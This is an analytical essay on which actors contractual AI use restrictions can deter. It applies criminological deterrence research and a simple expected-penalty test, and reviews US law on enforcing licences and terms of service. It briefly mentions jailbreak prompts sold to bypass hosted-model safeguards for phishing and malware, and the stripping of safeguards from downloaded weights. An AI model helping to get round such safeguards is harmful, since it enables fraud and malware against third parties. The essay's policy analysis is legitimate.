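# Which actors contractual AI use restrictions can deter, and which they cannot

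## How a contract term could deter anyone

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids using an artificial intelligence (AI) model for stated purposes, such as developing weapons, committing fraud or doing military work. Companies that develop models usually list these restrictions in an acceptable use policy, which they make binding through a licence or terms of service. Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models, for example, forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

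A contract term can change behaviour without physically stopping anyone, because some people keep to terms they have accepted and others fear the consequences of a breach. Deterrence here means refraining from an act because of the penalty one expects for it, so it covers only the second group. How much users have to fear depends a good deal on how they get access to the model.

### Licences and terms of service

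A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers, without the developer seeing what they do with it. The developer binds users through a copyright licence, which lets them copy and run the files on condition that they follow the acceptable use policy. A user who breaks the condition can lose that permission, and the developer can then demand that they stop and delete their copies, or sue. Lawyers question several of these steps, including whether copyright protects weights at all. To enforce the licence, the developer also has to find out about the breach.

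A hosted model stays on the supplier's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. They accept the supplier's terms of service when they open an account. The supplier can scan requests, refuse some of them and close the account without going to court. But it may not know who the user is, since an account may require only an email address and a means of payment.

So users who breach nearly identical restrictions can face quite different risks. The supplier of a hosted model has a good chance of noticing a breach but often has little power to penalize the person behind it. If the user has downloaded the weights, the developer may in principle have a large legal claim but has almost no chance of learning about the breach.

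### Certainty, severity and speed

Theorists of punishment since Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham have described threats by their certainty (how likely an actor thinks a penalty is), their severity (how large it would be) and their speed, which criminologists call celerity (how soon it follows the act). The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews decades of research and concludes that certainty matters more than severity. He narrows the older claim about certainty to the certainty of getting caught, and finds much thinner evidence for the later stages of conviction and sentence.

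Some of the evidence against severity as a deterrent comes from studies of offenders reaching adulthood. In Florida, an offender who turns 18 passes from the juvenile to the adult courts, where punishment is more likely and heavier. Lee and McCrary, in an analysis that Nagin singles out for its care, looked for a sudden fall in offending at that age and found a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Hjalmarsson found that young American men noticed the change when they reached the age of majority in their state, raising their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by an average of 5.2 percentage points. She found no convincing sign that they offended less. The chance of arrest, which Nagin considers the effective deterrent, does not obviously change at that age.

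Harsher penalties can deter some crime. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They found arrest rates about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one, a moderate effect for such a severe penalty. By comparison, Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which police roughly doubled their patrols at crime hot spots, and crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 percent without any change in sentencing.

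However, even certain detection deters only if a penalty follows. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes from this that the consequence must be unpleasant but need not be draconian. This matters for hosted models, where a supplier may be nearly certain to spot a breach but then do nothing worse than close a free account.

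Speed is the least settled of the three. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin points out that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since a person would always rather pay a fine later but may well want to get other punishments over with. The theory is a little clearer for contracts, because damages are money, and a judgment several years away should deter less than immediate account closure.

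Two further findings limit how much we should expect threats to deter. First, Tyler, a psychologist who studies why people obey rules, accepts that deterrence works but describes its effects as typically weak. In MacCoun's study of drug laws, differences in how risky people thought drug use was explained about five percent of the variation in who used drugs. Second, people respond to the risk they believe they run, and Pickett and Roche's *Arrested Development* (2016) reports that several earlier studies found no relation between actual and perceived risk. More patrols did reduce crime in the policing experiments, possibly because people notice an officer on the corner but not a change in the arrest statistics. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, harsher laws do little partly because offenders know little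 about the penalties for particular crimes.

An AI developer that enforces its terms quietly is therefore unlikely to raise the perceived risk, though publicity alone might raise it for a while. Ross, whose work Tyler describes, found that a well-publicised crackdown on drunken driving reduced offences until the public worked out that the real chance of getting caught was still low. Offending then returned to its old level.

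All of this evidence concerns criminal law, and the threat from a contract is mostly weaker. The developer has to detect breaches itself and pay for the lawsuit, and nobody goes to prison for breach of contract as such. The closest parallel to a contract in Tyler's review is his research with Blader, which found that both sanctions and rewards affected employees' compliance with workplace rules, but an employer sees its staff every day. The certainty of a penalty probably still matters more than its severity under a contract, since this seems to reflect how people treat remote risks in general, though the sizes of the effects may differ.

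### A simple test

Gary Becker's economic model of crime, which Nagin cites as the classic statement, treats the offender as someone who weighs gains against expected penalties. A stripped-down version will do for contract terms. Suppose an actor knows that a term exists (a large assumption, since few people read terms). Then the threat deters that actor if

p × S > B

where p is the chance, as the actor perceives it, that someone will identify and penalise them, S is what they would actually lose, and B is what they gain from the forbidden use over and above the best substitute, meaning another model that would serve the same purpose.

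S is the actor's real loss, which can be far below what the contract entitles the developer to claim, as when the user owns nothing or lives where no court will enforce a judgment. B is how much more the actor gains from the forbidden use of the restricted model than from the best alternative. If a firm could earn $1 million from a forbidden use of one model and $800,000 from the same use of an unrestricted one, its B is $200,000. Where a good substitute exists, B is close to zero and even a weak threat will keep people off the restricted model, but they will use the substitute instead and the harm will be much the same.

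Nagin notes that the certainty of punishment, p, is a product of several conditional probabilities, and the same is true for a contract. Suppose a company thinks there is a 25 percent chance that an outsider learns of its breach, an 80 percent chance that the developer can then prove it, a 50 percent chance that the developer chooses to act, and a 50 percent chance that the action succeeds. Multiplied together, these give a 5 percent chance of punishment, much lower than the chance at any single stage.

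The table applies the test to three actors. All the figures are invented.

| Actor | B | p | S | p × S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company planning a forbidden commercial use | $200,000 | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | Refrains |
| Anonymous user of a hosted model | $500 | 90% | $20, the price of a new account | $18 | Goes ahead |
| Anonymous user of downloaded weights | $500 | 0.0001% | $50,000 | 5 cents | Goes ahead |

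The company refrains, and would go ahead only if it put p below 1 percent or found a use worth more than $1 million. The user of downloaded weights has the same break-even point, since the $500 gain is also 1 percent of the $50,000 penalty. But the company's p is five times the break-even figure, while the downloader's is one ten-thousandth of it. Making the downloader's penalty ten times larger would raise the expected cost only from 5 cents to 50 cents, still far below the $500 gain.

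The supplier of the hosted model has the opposite problem with its anonymous user. Detection is already close to certain, and perfecting it would add only $2 to the expected penalty, so the supplier needs to raise S instead. If it checked identities, so that a ban meant losing access worth $2,000, the expected penalty would be $1,800 and the same user would stop. Even the current expected penalty of $18 would deter a marginal user, one whose gain from the forbidden use is so small (say, $10) that a modest risk could change the decision.

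The test is crude because it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $20 million as equal to the certain loss of $200,000, whereas Nagin's review implies that the certain loss would deter more people. Tyler cites an argument by Paternoster that risks have little or no effect on behaviour below a threshold likelihood of around 30 percent. If this applied to companies, one that perceived a 5 percent risk would ignore it however large the penalty, which would contradict the first row of the table. But the figure comes from research on individuals and crime, and a firm whose lawyers routinely assess small risks may well behave more as the test predicts. Whether companies respond to small risks is perhaps the most important question the test leaves open, because the case for deterring them rests on large penalties that are unlikely to be imposed.

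The test may also understate the threat to a company. Nagin describes what Williams and Hawkins call "fear of arrest", the fear that a person can lose friends, standing and work through arrest itself, whatever the court later does. A firm publicly caught breaking a developer's terms could likewise lose customers before anyone files a claim. In the figures above, the probability of both exposure and proof is 20 percent. If exposure alone would cost the firm $2 million in lost business, the expected loss is $400,000, which is twice B even without a lawsuit.

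Some people do not calculate before they act. More than half of the 113 California robbers Feeney interviewed reported no planning before their last crime. Tyler's review suggests that deterrence works better for economically motivated offences than for ones committed in the heat of the moment. Many forbidden uses of AI take some planning, so the formula may fit them better than robbery, though it will fit a fraud ring better than someone tormenting a former partner.

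### People whom no threat moves

An average effect can hide large differences in how people respond to penalties. Pogarsky (2002), in *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, divided potential offenders into acute conformists, who would not offend anyway because they feel obliged to follow rules; the deterrable, who would offend but respond to penalties; and the incorrigible, whom the threat of punishment does not influence. He asked 412 university students to imagine that they had been drinking and say how likely they would be to drive home. Wright, Caspi and colleagues (2004) explain in *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?* that he compared this answer with what the students said they would do if there were no chance of getting caught. Those who became more willing to drive counted as deterrable. Those who put their chance of driving at 50 percent or more,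 and did not change their answer when the risk was removed, counted as incorrigible.

Pogarsky classed 62 percent of the students as deterrable and concluded that the other 38 percent were unresponsive to the threat of criminal penalties. The US government's abstract of the study splits the unresponsive group into 21 percent acute conformists and 8 percent incorrigible, but these add up to 29 percent, not 38, so only the 38 percent total is safe to use. Among the deterrable students, the perceived certainty and severity of punishment were both associated with a lower intention to drive drunk. Neither had any effect among the incorrigible. Past drunk driving was least common among the conformists and most common among the incorrigible.

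Wright and colleagues object that the result is partly built in, since Pogarsky defined the groups by their response to risk and then found that they responded differently to risk. The scheme is also hard to apply elsewhere because the survey compared the ordinary risk of getting caught with no risk, so a student who ignored the ordinary risk might still have responded to a much larger one. In the test above, "incorrigible" can describe a person with a very large B, one who never weighs p × S, or one who finds the present p × S too small to matter. A developer can influence the third by raising p × S.

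Wright and colleagues' own findings also differ from Pogarsky's on the people most prone to crime. They used a study that followed people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, from birth to age 26, and analyzed 1,002 of its members. At 18 and 21, the members estimated how often they would get caught if they committed a given crime on ten different days. At 26, they reported the crimes they had committed in the past year. The perceived risks and costs of crime mattered most among the members most prone to crime. Wright and colleagues compare the threat of punishment to the price of prime rib. A restaurant can sell more prime rib by cutting the price, but not to vegetarians, who correspond to people with no wish to offend.

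Other studies differ on whether threats deter the most motivated offenders. *Drinking and Driving in America*, based on a national survey of 4,008 people, concludes that deterrence policies are probably least effective for frequent drink-drivers and unnecessary for people who do not drink and drive. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, followed about 1,300 serious young offenders for seven years and found that a high likelihood of detection and arrest could reduce reoffending for some of them, while heavier penalties had limited effect. There is fair agreement that threats make little difference to people who would comply anyway. Whether threats also fail to deter the most motivated is an open question, and a criminal record alone does not show that someone cannot be deterred.

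The same person can also fall into different classes for different offences. Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018), in *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, found that this happened often when they applied Pogarsky's method to 428 convicted felons, using scenarios about drunk driving, aggravated assault and commercial robbery. The traits that predicted deterrability for one offence did little to predict it for another. For AI, this means that an actor is deterrable only with respect to a particular use. A company might refuse weapons work under any terms, give up a forbidden commercial use only because it fears a lawsuit, and ignore a restriction that it considers silly.

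Acute conformists also make deterrence harder to detect. An outside observer cannot easily distinguish a university that obeys a licence out of habit from one that obeys because its lawyers fear the consequences of a breach, so compliance by respectable organisations is weak evidence of deterrence. The two motives may also be connected. *Deterrability and Moral Judgment* (2021), a review chapter, reports that emerging research suggests people with a strong sense of obligation to obey the law may respond more to threats than others do.

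### Stopping a user without deterring one

Suppliers of hosted models can prevent some uses without threatening a penalty. A supplier can train its model to decline certain requests, filter requests before they reach the model, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. These measures work even on users whom penalties would not deter. Criminologists similarly distinguish deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crime by locking up the offender.

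Nagin describes incapacitation as part of the fallout when deterrence has failed, and closing an account is an example. If a supplier announces that it has closed a thousand accounts for fraud, it has counted a thousand cases in which its terms did not deter. The count leaves out the people who were deterred, because they never sent a request. Nagin similarly argues that in policing, arrests per reported crime are a poor measure of the risk that offenders perceive, because they leave out every opportunity that someone passed up as too dangerous.

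One action can both incapacitate and deter. Closing an account stops that user for the moment and may frighten others who hear about it. It may also discourage the same user from coming back, although Nagin and his co-authors found that imprisonment, the parallel case in criminal justice, had no effect on later offending or made it slightly worse. Removing one offender does not always prevent the offence. Tyler reports an estimate by Kleiman that incapacitation lowers the general crime rate by only around six percent, because in most cases someone else takes up the opportunity. With a hosted model, the same person can return under a new email address.

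Visible monitoring probably deters more than account closures do. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to try, and only secondarily by arresting them afterwards. A supplier that tells users it scans their requests does something similar, and the contract term helps by specifying what it scans for. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse requests before release, but afterwards can't monitor users or cut off their access, so only the threat in the licence is left to deter them.

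## Three views of whom the restrictions reach

Writers on use restrictions disagree mostly about which users the restrictions deter, and few claim that they deter everyone or no one. Some expect them to make organisations comply. Others think they restrain only people who would have behaved well anyway, and a third group trusts them only where the supplier can see the use and cut it off. Two of these views can appear in the same paper because they concern different users.

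### Organisations with lawyers

The case for deterrence comes mainly from the people who design the licences. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a group of researchers and lawyers, drafts licences that developers can attach to their models, with the stated aim of preventing "irresponsible and harmful applications". In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), several of them RAIL members, argue that the alternatives are weak because nobody can enforce a company's ethical guidelines and legislation lags behind the technology. A developer can attach a licence today, and can sue a user who violates it for breach of contract or for infringing intellectual property.

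They argue that corporations and other organisations, including ones that deploy high-risk AI systems, put software through stringent legal review, so use restrictions are likely to be "self-enforced to avoid the risk of expensive litigation". For example, a company lawyer might read a model's licence, find that it forbids what an engineer wants to do and refuse the request, without the model's developer ever hearing about it.

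This argument is better than it may look, because it avoids the problem of detection. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what users do with it, but a company's own lawyers know its plans, and it is their job to worry about unlikely lawsuits. The sample licence at the end of the paper would also let the developer make an offender destroy every copy and certify this in writing, post a notice of the violation on the developer's website for a year, and notify everyone affected. A firm with customers would fear that notice far more than an anonymous user would.

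The uses that Contractor and colleagues would restrict also fit the argument. To show how a developer might draft restrictions, they used IBM's published descriptions of five models to write a clause for each. One clause would forbid using an image-captioning model to identify things for visually impaired people, because the model guesses even at objects it never saw in training. Another would confine a weather model to the northeastern United States, where its training data came from. A company could break either rule through haste or optimism, without wishing to harm anyone, and a legal reviewer might well catch the violation.

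However, Contractor and colleagues accept that licences are useful only if someone enforces them, and they give the example of a large corporation that violates the terms of an independent developer with little money. But large corporations are the users whom the fear of litigation is supposed to deter. If a corporation's lawyers know that the developer can't afford to sue, the expense of litigation protects the corporation. Contractor and colleagues suggest that developers could publish lists of violations and share pro bono lawyers, but think naming and shaming may have limited effect.

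Some companies outside the RAIL group also expect a deterrent effect. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, wrote in *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023) that the restrictions in one RAIL licence would "at the very least, deter some" people from harmful uses. It did not say which people, and it admitted that the practical implications of the terms were unclear. It gave at least as much weight to the licence's role as a signal that ethics matter. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, which summarises a webinar with members of the RAIL group, the licences began partly as an attempt to set norms among AI developers. Some of the benefit these writers expect would therefore remain even if nobody feared a lawsuit.

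The licences spread quickly at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found that 209 repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a RAIL licence in September 2022, and 41,700 had one in January 2024. These figures show that many developers want to restrict how people use their work, but they don't measure whether any user refrained from anything.

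### Binding the wrong people

The opposing view predates AI licences. In 2012 the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman argued in the GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that restrictions on use would achieve little of what developers want from them. He considered a clause against fraud superfluous where fraud is already a crime. He also argued that a clause against torture would not work, because states often condone torture by their own security forces, and a developer would have to ask the courts of such a state to enforce the licence.

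Stallman's argument is strongest for the worst uses, but it leaves out legal uses that a developer wants to forbid. For example, the licence that GitLab discussed forbids giving medical advice. Where the law allows medical chatbots, a firm that wanted to sell one might face no threat other than the licence.

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) raise a similar objection about AI. They argue that a developer who relies on licences alone assumes that malicious users will respect the terms and that it can take legal action against those who don't. But the user may live in a country that does not enforce licences. The developer may also struggle to identify the user or send a cease-and-desist letter, and may lack the resources to monitor compliance.

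Leaks make this worse because they let people get a model without agreeing to its terms. Meta released its first Llama model only to vetted applicants who agreed to its terms, but the weights were soon available to download on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues also point out that malicious users can get around restricted access if even one equally capable model is openly available. Their point applies equally to restrictive licences.

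Henderson and colleagues worry about an oppressive government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents, a rogue actor who turns commercial drones into munitions, and someone who uses a drug-discovery system to design nerve agents. The threat of legal action from a developer seems unlikely to deter any of them. Henderson and colleagues think every safeguard, including licences, makes misuse somewhat harder, but they want the model itself to be the last line of defence. They propose training models to be harder to adapt to harmful tasks. In a small experiment, this method largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender while leaving it able to classify their professions.

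An article in Tech Policy Press calls licences "meaningless" against nation-states, militaries and scammers, arguing that these actors already operate outside the law. But a defence ministry that buys software under contract has little in common with a scam ring. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* mentions that John Weitzmann of Wikimedia has also argued that use restrictions are ineffective.

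The Free Software Foundation fits this camp less well. According to Slashdot's April 2026 report, *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*, the foundation objects mainly that the licences take freedom away from users. It does not doubt that a licence can bind people, and it recommends that authors entrust their copyrights to organisations with the resources to enforce copyleft, a term that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same conditions. A breach of copyleft is probably easier to spot than a forbidden use, because it involves distributing something, while a forbidden use can happen entirely in private.

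Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about open licensing (and not the Mitchell who co-wrote *Self-Destructing Models*), stands somewhere between the two views. His *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, from early 2023, discusses a licence that the RAIL group produced with the research collaboration BigScience. Anyone who passes on a model under Open RAIL-M must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision". This obliges them to make the restrictions enforceable, but perhaps not to enforce them, and the licence leaves open who may do so. Suppose BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. He can't tell from the licence whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act.

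Even so, Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat "can work surprisingly well as deterrent". It works on people who can be found and held to account, in court or through their reputation, and who read the terms because they know they are vulnerable. Against a user with no money, the most a lawyer might win is a promise to stop, which doesn't pay the lawyer. He would like a licence that required downstream developers to enforce its terms and report suspected violations, and that let victims of abuse sue. He expects such a licence would deter more people even before anyone sent a threatening letter. In the p × S test, these changes would mostly raise p, because more people would look for breaches and more of them could act.

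Kate Downing, another lawyer who writes about open licensing, also found gaps in the enforcement mechanisms of the RAIL licences and outlined two structures that might close them. She discussed whether ethically motivated terms are enforceable at all. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, praised her proposals but challenged the idea that a licence term has no legal force because it is vague.

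Vague terms could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A cautious firm may avoid anything close to what a vague rule prohibits because its lawyers can't tell where the rule ends. A less cautious firm can persuade itself that it complies. Contractor and colleagues consider this likely under the JSON licence, which requires the software to be used for good and not evil. If so, vague terms will most affect the firms that were least likely to do harm. These firms resemble Pogarsky's acute conformists, who did not need threats to comply.

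### Suppliers who can cut users off

Contractor and colleagues expect firms to police themselves, but they also draw the distinction behind the third view. Some licensors run an app store or a cloud service and can cut off a user who breaks the terms. The rest "must rely on the threat of legal action". They add that ending the service could be easier than litigation for AI systems in the cloud, because litigation takes a great deal of time and money.

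Account closure avoids most of the problems that Henderson and colleagues find with licences. A supplier that closes an account does not need a court, the user's real name, or a foreign government willing to enforce a judgment. Henderson and colleagues agree that hosting a model lets the developer cut off malicious users at any time. But monitoring takes considerable resources, and some research groups can't afford to host a model at all. Hosting also doesn't stop every misuse. Henderson and colleagues describe hackers selling prompts that bypassed OpenAI's safeguards and let buyers generate phishing emails and malware.

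Both papers treat cutting off access as a way to enforce terms, and neither claims that the fear of losing an account keeps people from trying to break them. Losing access will deter only users who value the account. A firm that has built its product on a hosted model, for example, could lose much of its business overnight. So the third view may cover many of the same organisations as the first and differ only in the threat, which they have more reason to believe.

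By 2025, members of the RAIL group were themselves worried about how little licensors can see of what users do. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) describes the tools for tracking whether users keep to a licence as "severely lacking". Automated scanners can find licensed code inside a project but may not detect what the project uses it for. Large organisations might have the resources to track how people use their models, but academics and small developers may struggle to do so. Fingerprints that identify a model, or watermarks that identify its outputs, might eventually help.

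McDuff and colleagues warn that without better tools, cynicism about the licences might grow and violations might increase. They also think developers might give up on monitoring and instead weaken their models' performance in forbidden areas. This would prevent violations rather than deter them, much as Henderson and colleagues recommend.

### What the disagreement turns on

Hardly anyone in this debate expects a determined attacker to obey a licence. Mitchell says that some people and organisations don't care about terms, and Contractor and colleagues base their argument on legal review, which criminals do not carry out. The writers disagree about how much this matters and about several questions of fact.

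One question is whether the penalty is real. On this point, the first view requires only that a company's lawyers consider a lawsuit possible. But McDuff and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the clauses remained untested in court, and in a later legal analysis, Henderson and Mark Lemley question whether developers have much of a claim to bring. If company lawyers come to agree, the restrictions could become less of a deterrent even to cautious firms.

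The views also predict different behaviour. If organisations do police themselves, we should find companies that turned down a model, asked the developer for permission or changed a product because of a use restriction. Contractor and colleagues offer no such cases. Legal review may also miss many violations, since a company could approve a model for customer service and another team could put it to a forbidden use a year later. On the second view, criminals and hostile states would ignore the terms of any model they can get. The third view implies that the same kind of user will follow the terms more often with a hosted model than with downloaded weights.

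Users can probably find a substitute for a restricted model more easily now than in 2022. When Contractor and colleagues wrote that year, OpenAI's GPT-3 had reportedly cost more than $10 million to train and very few organisations could build a rival, so restricting such a model might have prevented the forbidden use altogether. Three years later, McDuff and colleagues found that, of the models on Hugging Face that carried a licence, 61.5 percent had ordinary open-source licences, which do not restrict use, and 12.1 percent had RAIL licences. Most of these models are much less capable than the best, so the count alone is weak evidence that users have good substitutes. But the unrestricted models included well-known families from Mistral, Alibaba and Microsoft. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had also put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released R1 without any, so a firm could have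 switched from V3 to R1 for a forbidden use without breaching either licence.

Finally, the writers disagree about who is dangerous. Contractor and colleagues worry about businesses that use a model for something it does badly, while Henderson and colleagues worry about governments and weapon-makers. Even if they agreed on how every kind of user behaves, they could disagree about how much the restrictions are worth, because a threat that reaches only companies is valuable if companies cause most of the harm. Developers who write their own restrictions seem to focus on more ordinary harms. McDuff and colleagues examined 308 licences made with the RAIL group's online generator and found that clauses on disinformation were among the most popular, while clauses on warfare, injury and death were less common. They suspect that developers considered those outcomes less likely, rather than less damaging.

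## Whether breaking the terms carries a real penalty

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), computer scientist Peter Henderson and law professor Mark Lemley conclude that AI developers would struggle to enforce most of their use restrictions in American courts, though a few narrow ones might be enforceable.

### Copyright in the weights

Copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person. It compared someone who prompts a model to a client who gives instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where engineers choose the data and the method, but a largely automated process with considerable randomness sets the model's billions of weights. They also argue that weights are purely functional,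 and US copyright does not cover procedures, systems or methods of operation.

Courts do protect ordinary software as object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which suggests they might protect model weights too. Nobody reads object code either, and a person who downloads a model copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This seems right, but the Copyright Office was discussing outputs, and its guidance leaves room for protecting works to which a person contributed enough. A developer could argue that months spent choosing data and correcting the model's behaviour amount to authorship.

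Developers have some weaker fallback arguments. One is that the weights are a compilation of the training data, but most developers start from data they don't own, such as the public web archive Common Crawl, and filter it automatically, which may not be creative enough to earn protection. The software that runs the weights is probably copyrightable, but users can switch to other software. A developer could even train a model to memorise text the developer owns and claim copyright in the copy inside the model. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because authors suing AI companies also argue that models contain copies of protected works.

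The licence loses most of its force if copyright does not protect the model's weights. If the law does not forbid copying them, users don't need permission, so the developer gains nothing by threatening to withdraw it.

Even a valid copyright might not let the owner sue for infringement when someone breaks the licence terms. American courts allow such a suit only over terms tied to the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to control copying. They treat other terms as promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. A rule against giving medical advice has little to do with copying, so it may well be a promise of this kind.

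### What a contract can still do

American courts readily find that people have agreed to a website's terms, as long as the site gives them reasonable notice. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence. But people often repost models elsewhere with the licence altered or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a site that let visitors use the image generator Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms. Someone who gets a model this way probably hasn't agreed to any terms.

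Federal copyright law can also block a contract claim. Contract law is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Congress deliberately left facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to copy, and pre-emption stops people from using state law to restrict that copying. Pre-emption can therefore apply to material that copyright does not protect, which probably includes weights and outputs.

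Courts disagree about how far federal copyright law overrides contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Illinois, held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright and so can be enforced. Many other courts have followed it. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, is stricter. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the court rejected its contract claim as a copyright claim in substance. Henderson and Lemley think an AI developer that sued a rival for training on its model's outputs would be in almost the same position.

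William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. Alsup held that X was using mass-market terms to build a private copyright system over posts it did not own, which conflicted with the purposes of federal copyright law. If other courts adopt his reasoning, many AI terms could be unenforceable even where they would be enforceable under *ProCD*.

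The risk of pre-emption is greatest for terms against training a competing model, the kind at issue in the distillation disputes, because they come closest to a ban on copying. Restrictions on harmful use are more likely to survive. If someone uses a model to impersonate a real person, for example, the developer's complaint is about the deception. Alsup accepted that state privacy laws would escape pre-emption, and Henderson and Lemley think that narrow terms against harm should escape for similar reasons. But they worry that developers have more commercial reason to enforce the terms against competitors.

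Alsup also made clear that his ruling did not cover contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A company that negotiates its own agreement with a developer may therefore face a stronger claim than a member of the public who clicked to accept the same restriction.

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that forbids surveillance. A start-up accepts the licence but posts a modified copy without the licence, and a security contractor downloads that copy. The contractor never agreed to the restriction, so the contract does not bind it. The developer may have a claim against the start-up for failing to pass on the restriction, but the start-up may have little money, and it is not the one spying on people. Copyright would solve this problem because it binds everyone, including people who never saw the licence.

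The developer would then have to show what it had lost, because courts usually award damages for breach of contract to compensate the claimant. That loss is hard to measure when somebody misuses a model that the developer gave away.

### Hacking law and the NSO case

Developers might hope to use laws against hacking instead, since these carry heavier penalties. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Many courts once applied it to people who had only broken a website's terms. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access do not violate the act just by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

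A user who talks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer is probably in the same position. Someone who strips the safeguards from downloaded weights has an even better defence, since the developer has already handed over the entire model. Some scholars argue that defeating a model's trained refusals could count as unauthorised access, but Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, gives a developer little help if the weights have no copyright. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's safeguards does not count as breaking a lock. A developer could also sue for trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property. But since *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California courts have required harm to the computer itself, and requests that break the terms do no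 more damage to a server than permitted ones.

The closest example of successful enforcement comes from outside AI. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, for using WhatsApp's servers to infect about 1,400 phones. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2020 ruling in the case as one of several that rejected trespass claims. But in December 2024 the court held NSO liable for hacking and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

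So a court can hold a named company to terms of service, even one whose customers are governments. But the contract claim accounted for little of the money, because California law does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone. The $445,000 is a better guide to what a contract claim might be worth. NSO had broken into phones, which made the hacking claim far stronger than it would be against a company that downloaded a model lawfully and then used it in a forbidden way. WhatsApp also belongs to Meta, which could afford six years of litigation.

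### What developers have done about breaches

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of developers suspending accounts for breaches of their use restrictions, but of none seeking damages or a court order. Microsoft has since sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over abuse of its hosted AI service, so at least one developer is willing to go to court.

There were good cases to bring, despite the lack of lawsuits. Licences for Stable Diffusion forbid using it to harass or exploit people, but many people have used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies behind websites that misused open models in this way. The suit relied on California's law on unfair business practices, not the models' licences, and the models' developers did not sue.

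In March 2023, Meta began sending takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to stop unofficial copies of its first Llama model from spreading. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests.

Some developers are among the largest companies in the world, so cost does not fully explain this record. Henderson and Lemley suggest that winning could also hurt a developer. Developers train their models on material from other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those sites' terms, so a developer that persuaded a court to enforce terms of service strictly would strengthen the claims of any website that wanted to sue it. If the developer lost, the ruling could weaken other developers' terms too.

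This is a plausible reason to expect few lawsuits, and company lawyers can work it out. It applies less to a suit against an obvious wrongdoer, where a developer could rely on narrow arguments about harm and might also win goodwill.

Court records may not capture every dispute. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, provide for arbitration. If an arbitrator imposed a penalty in private, it could hurt the person who paid it but would not deter others who never heard about it.

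Suppliers of hosted models act much more often when they can do so without a court. OpenAI banned a developer account after a political action committee used OpenAI's model to create a bot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban people who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure includes bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on where people may use its products, so we can't tell how many users lost an account because of a forbidden use. We also don't know how many forbidden uses went unpunished, so we can't calculate p.

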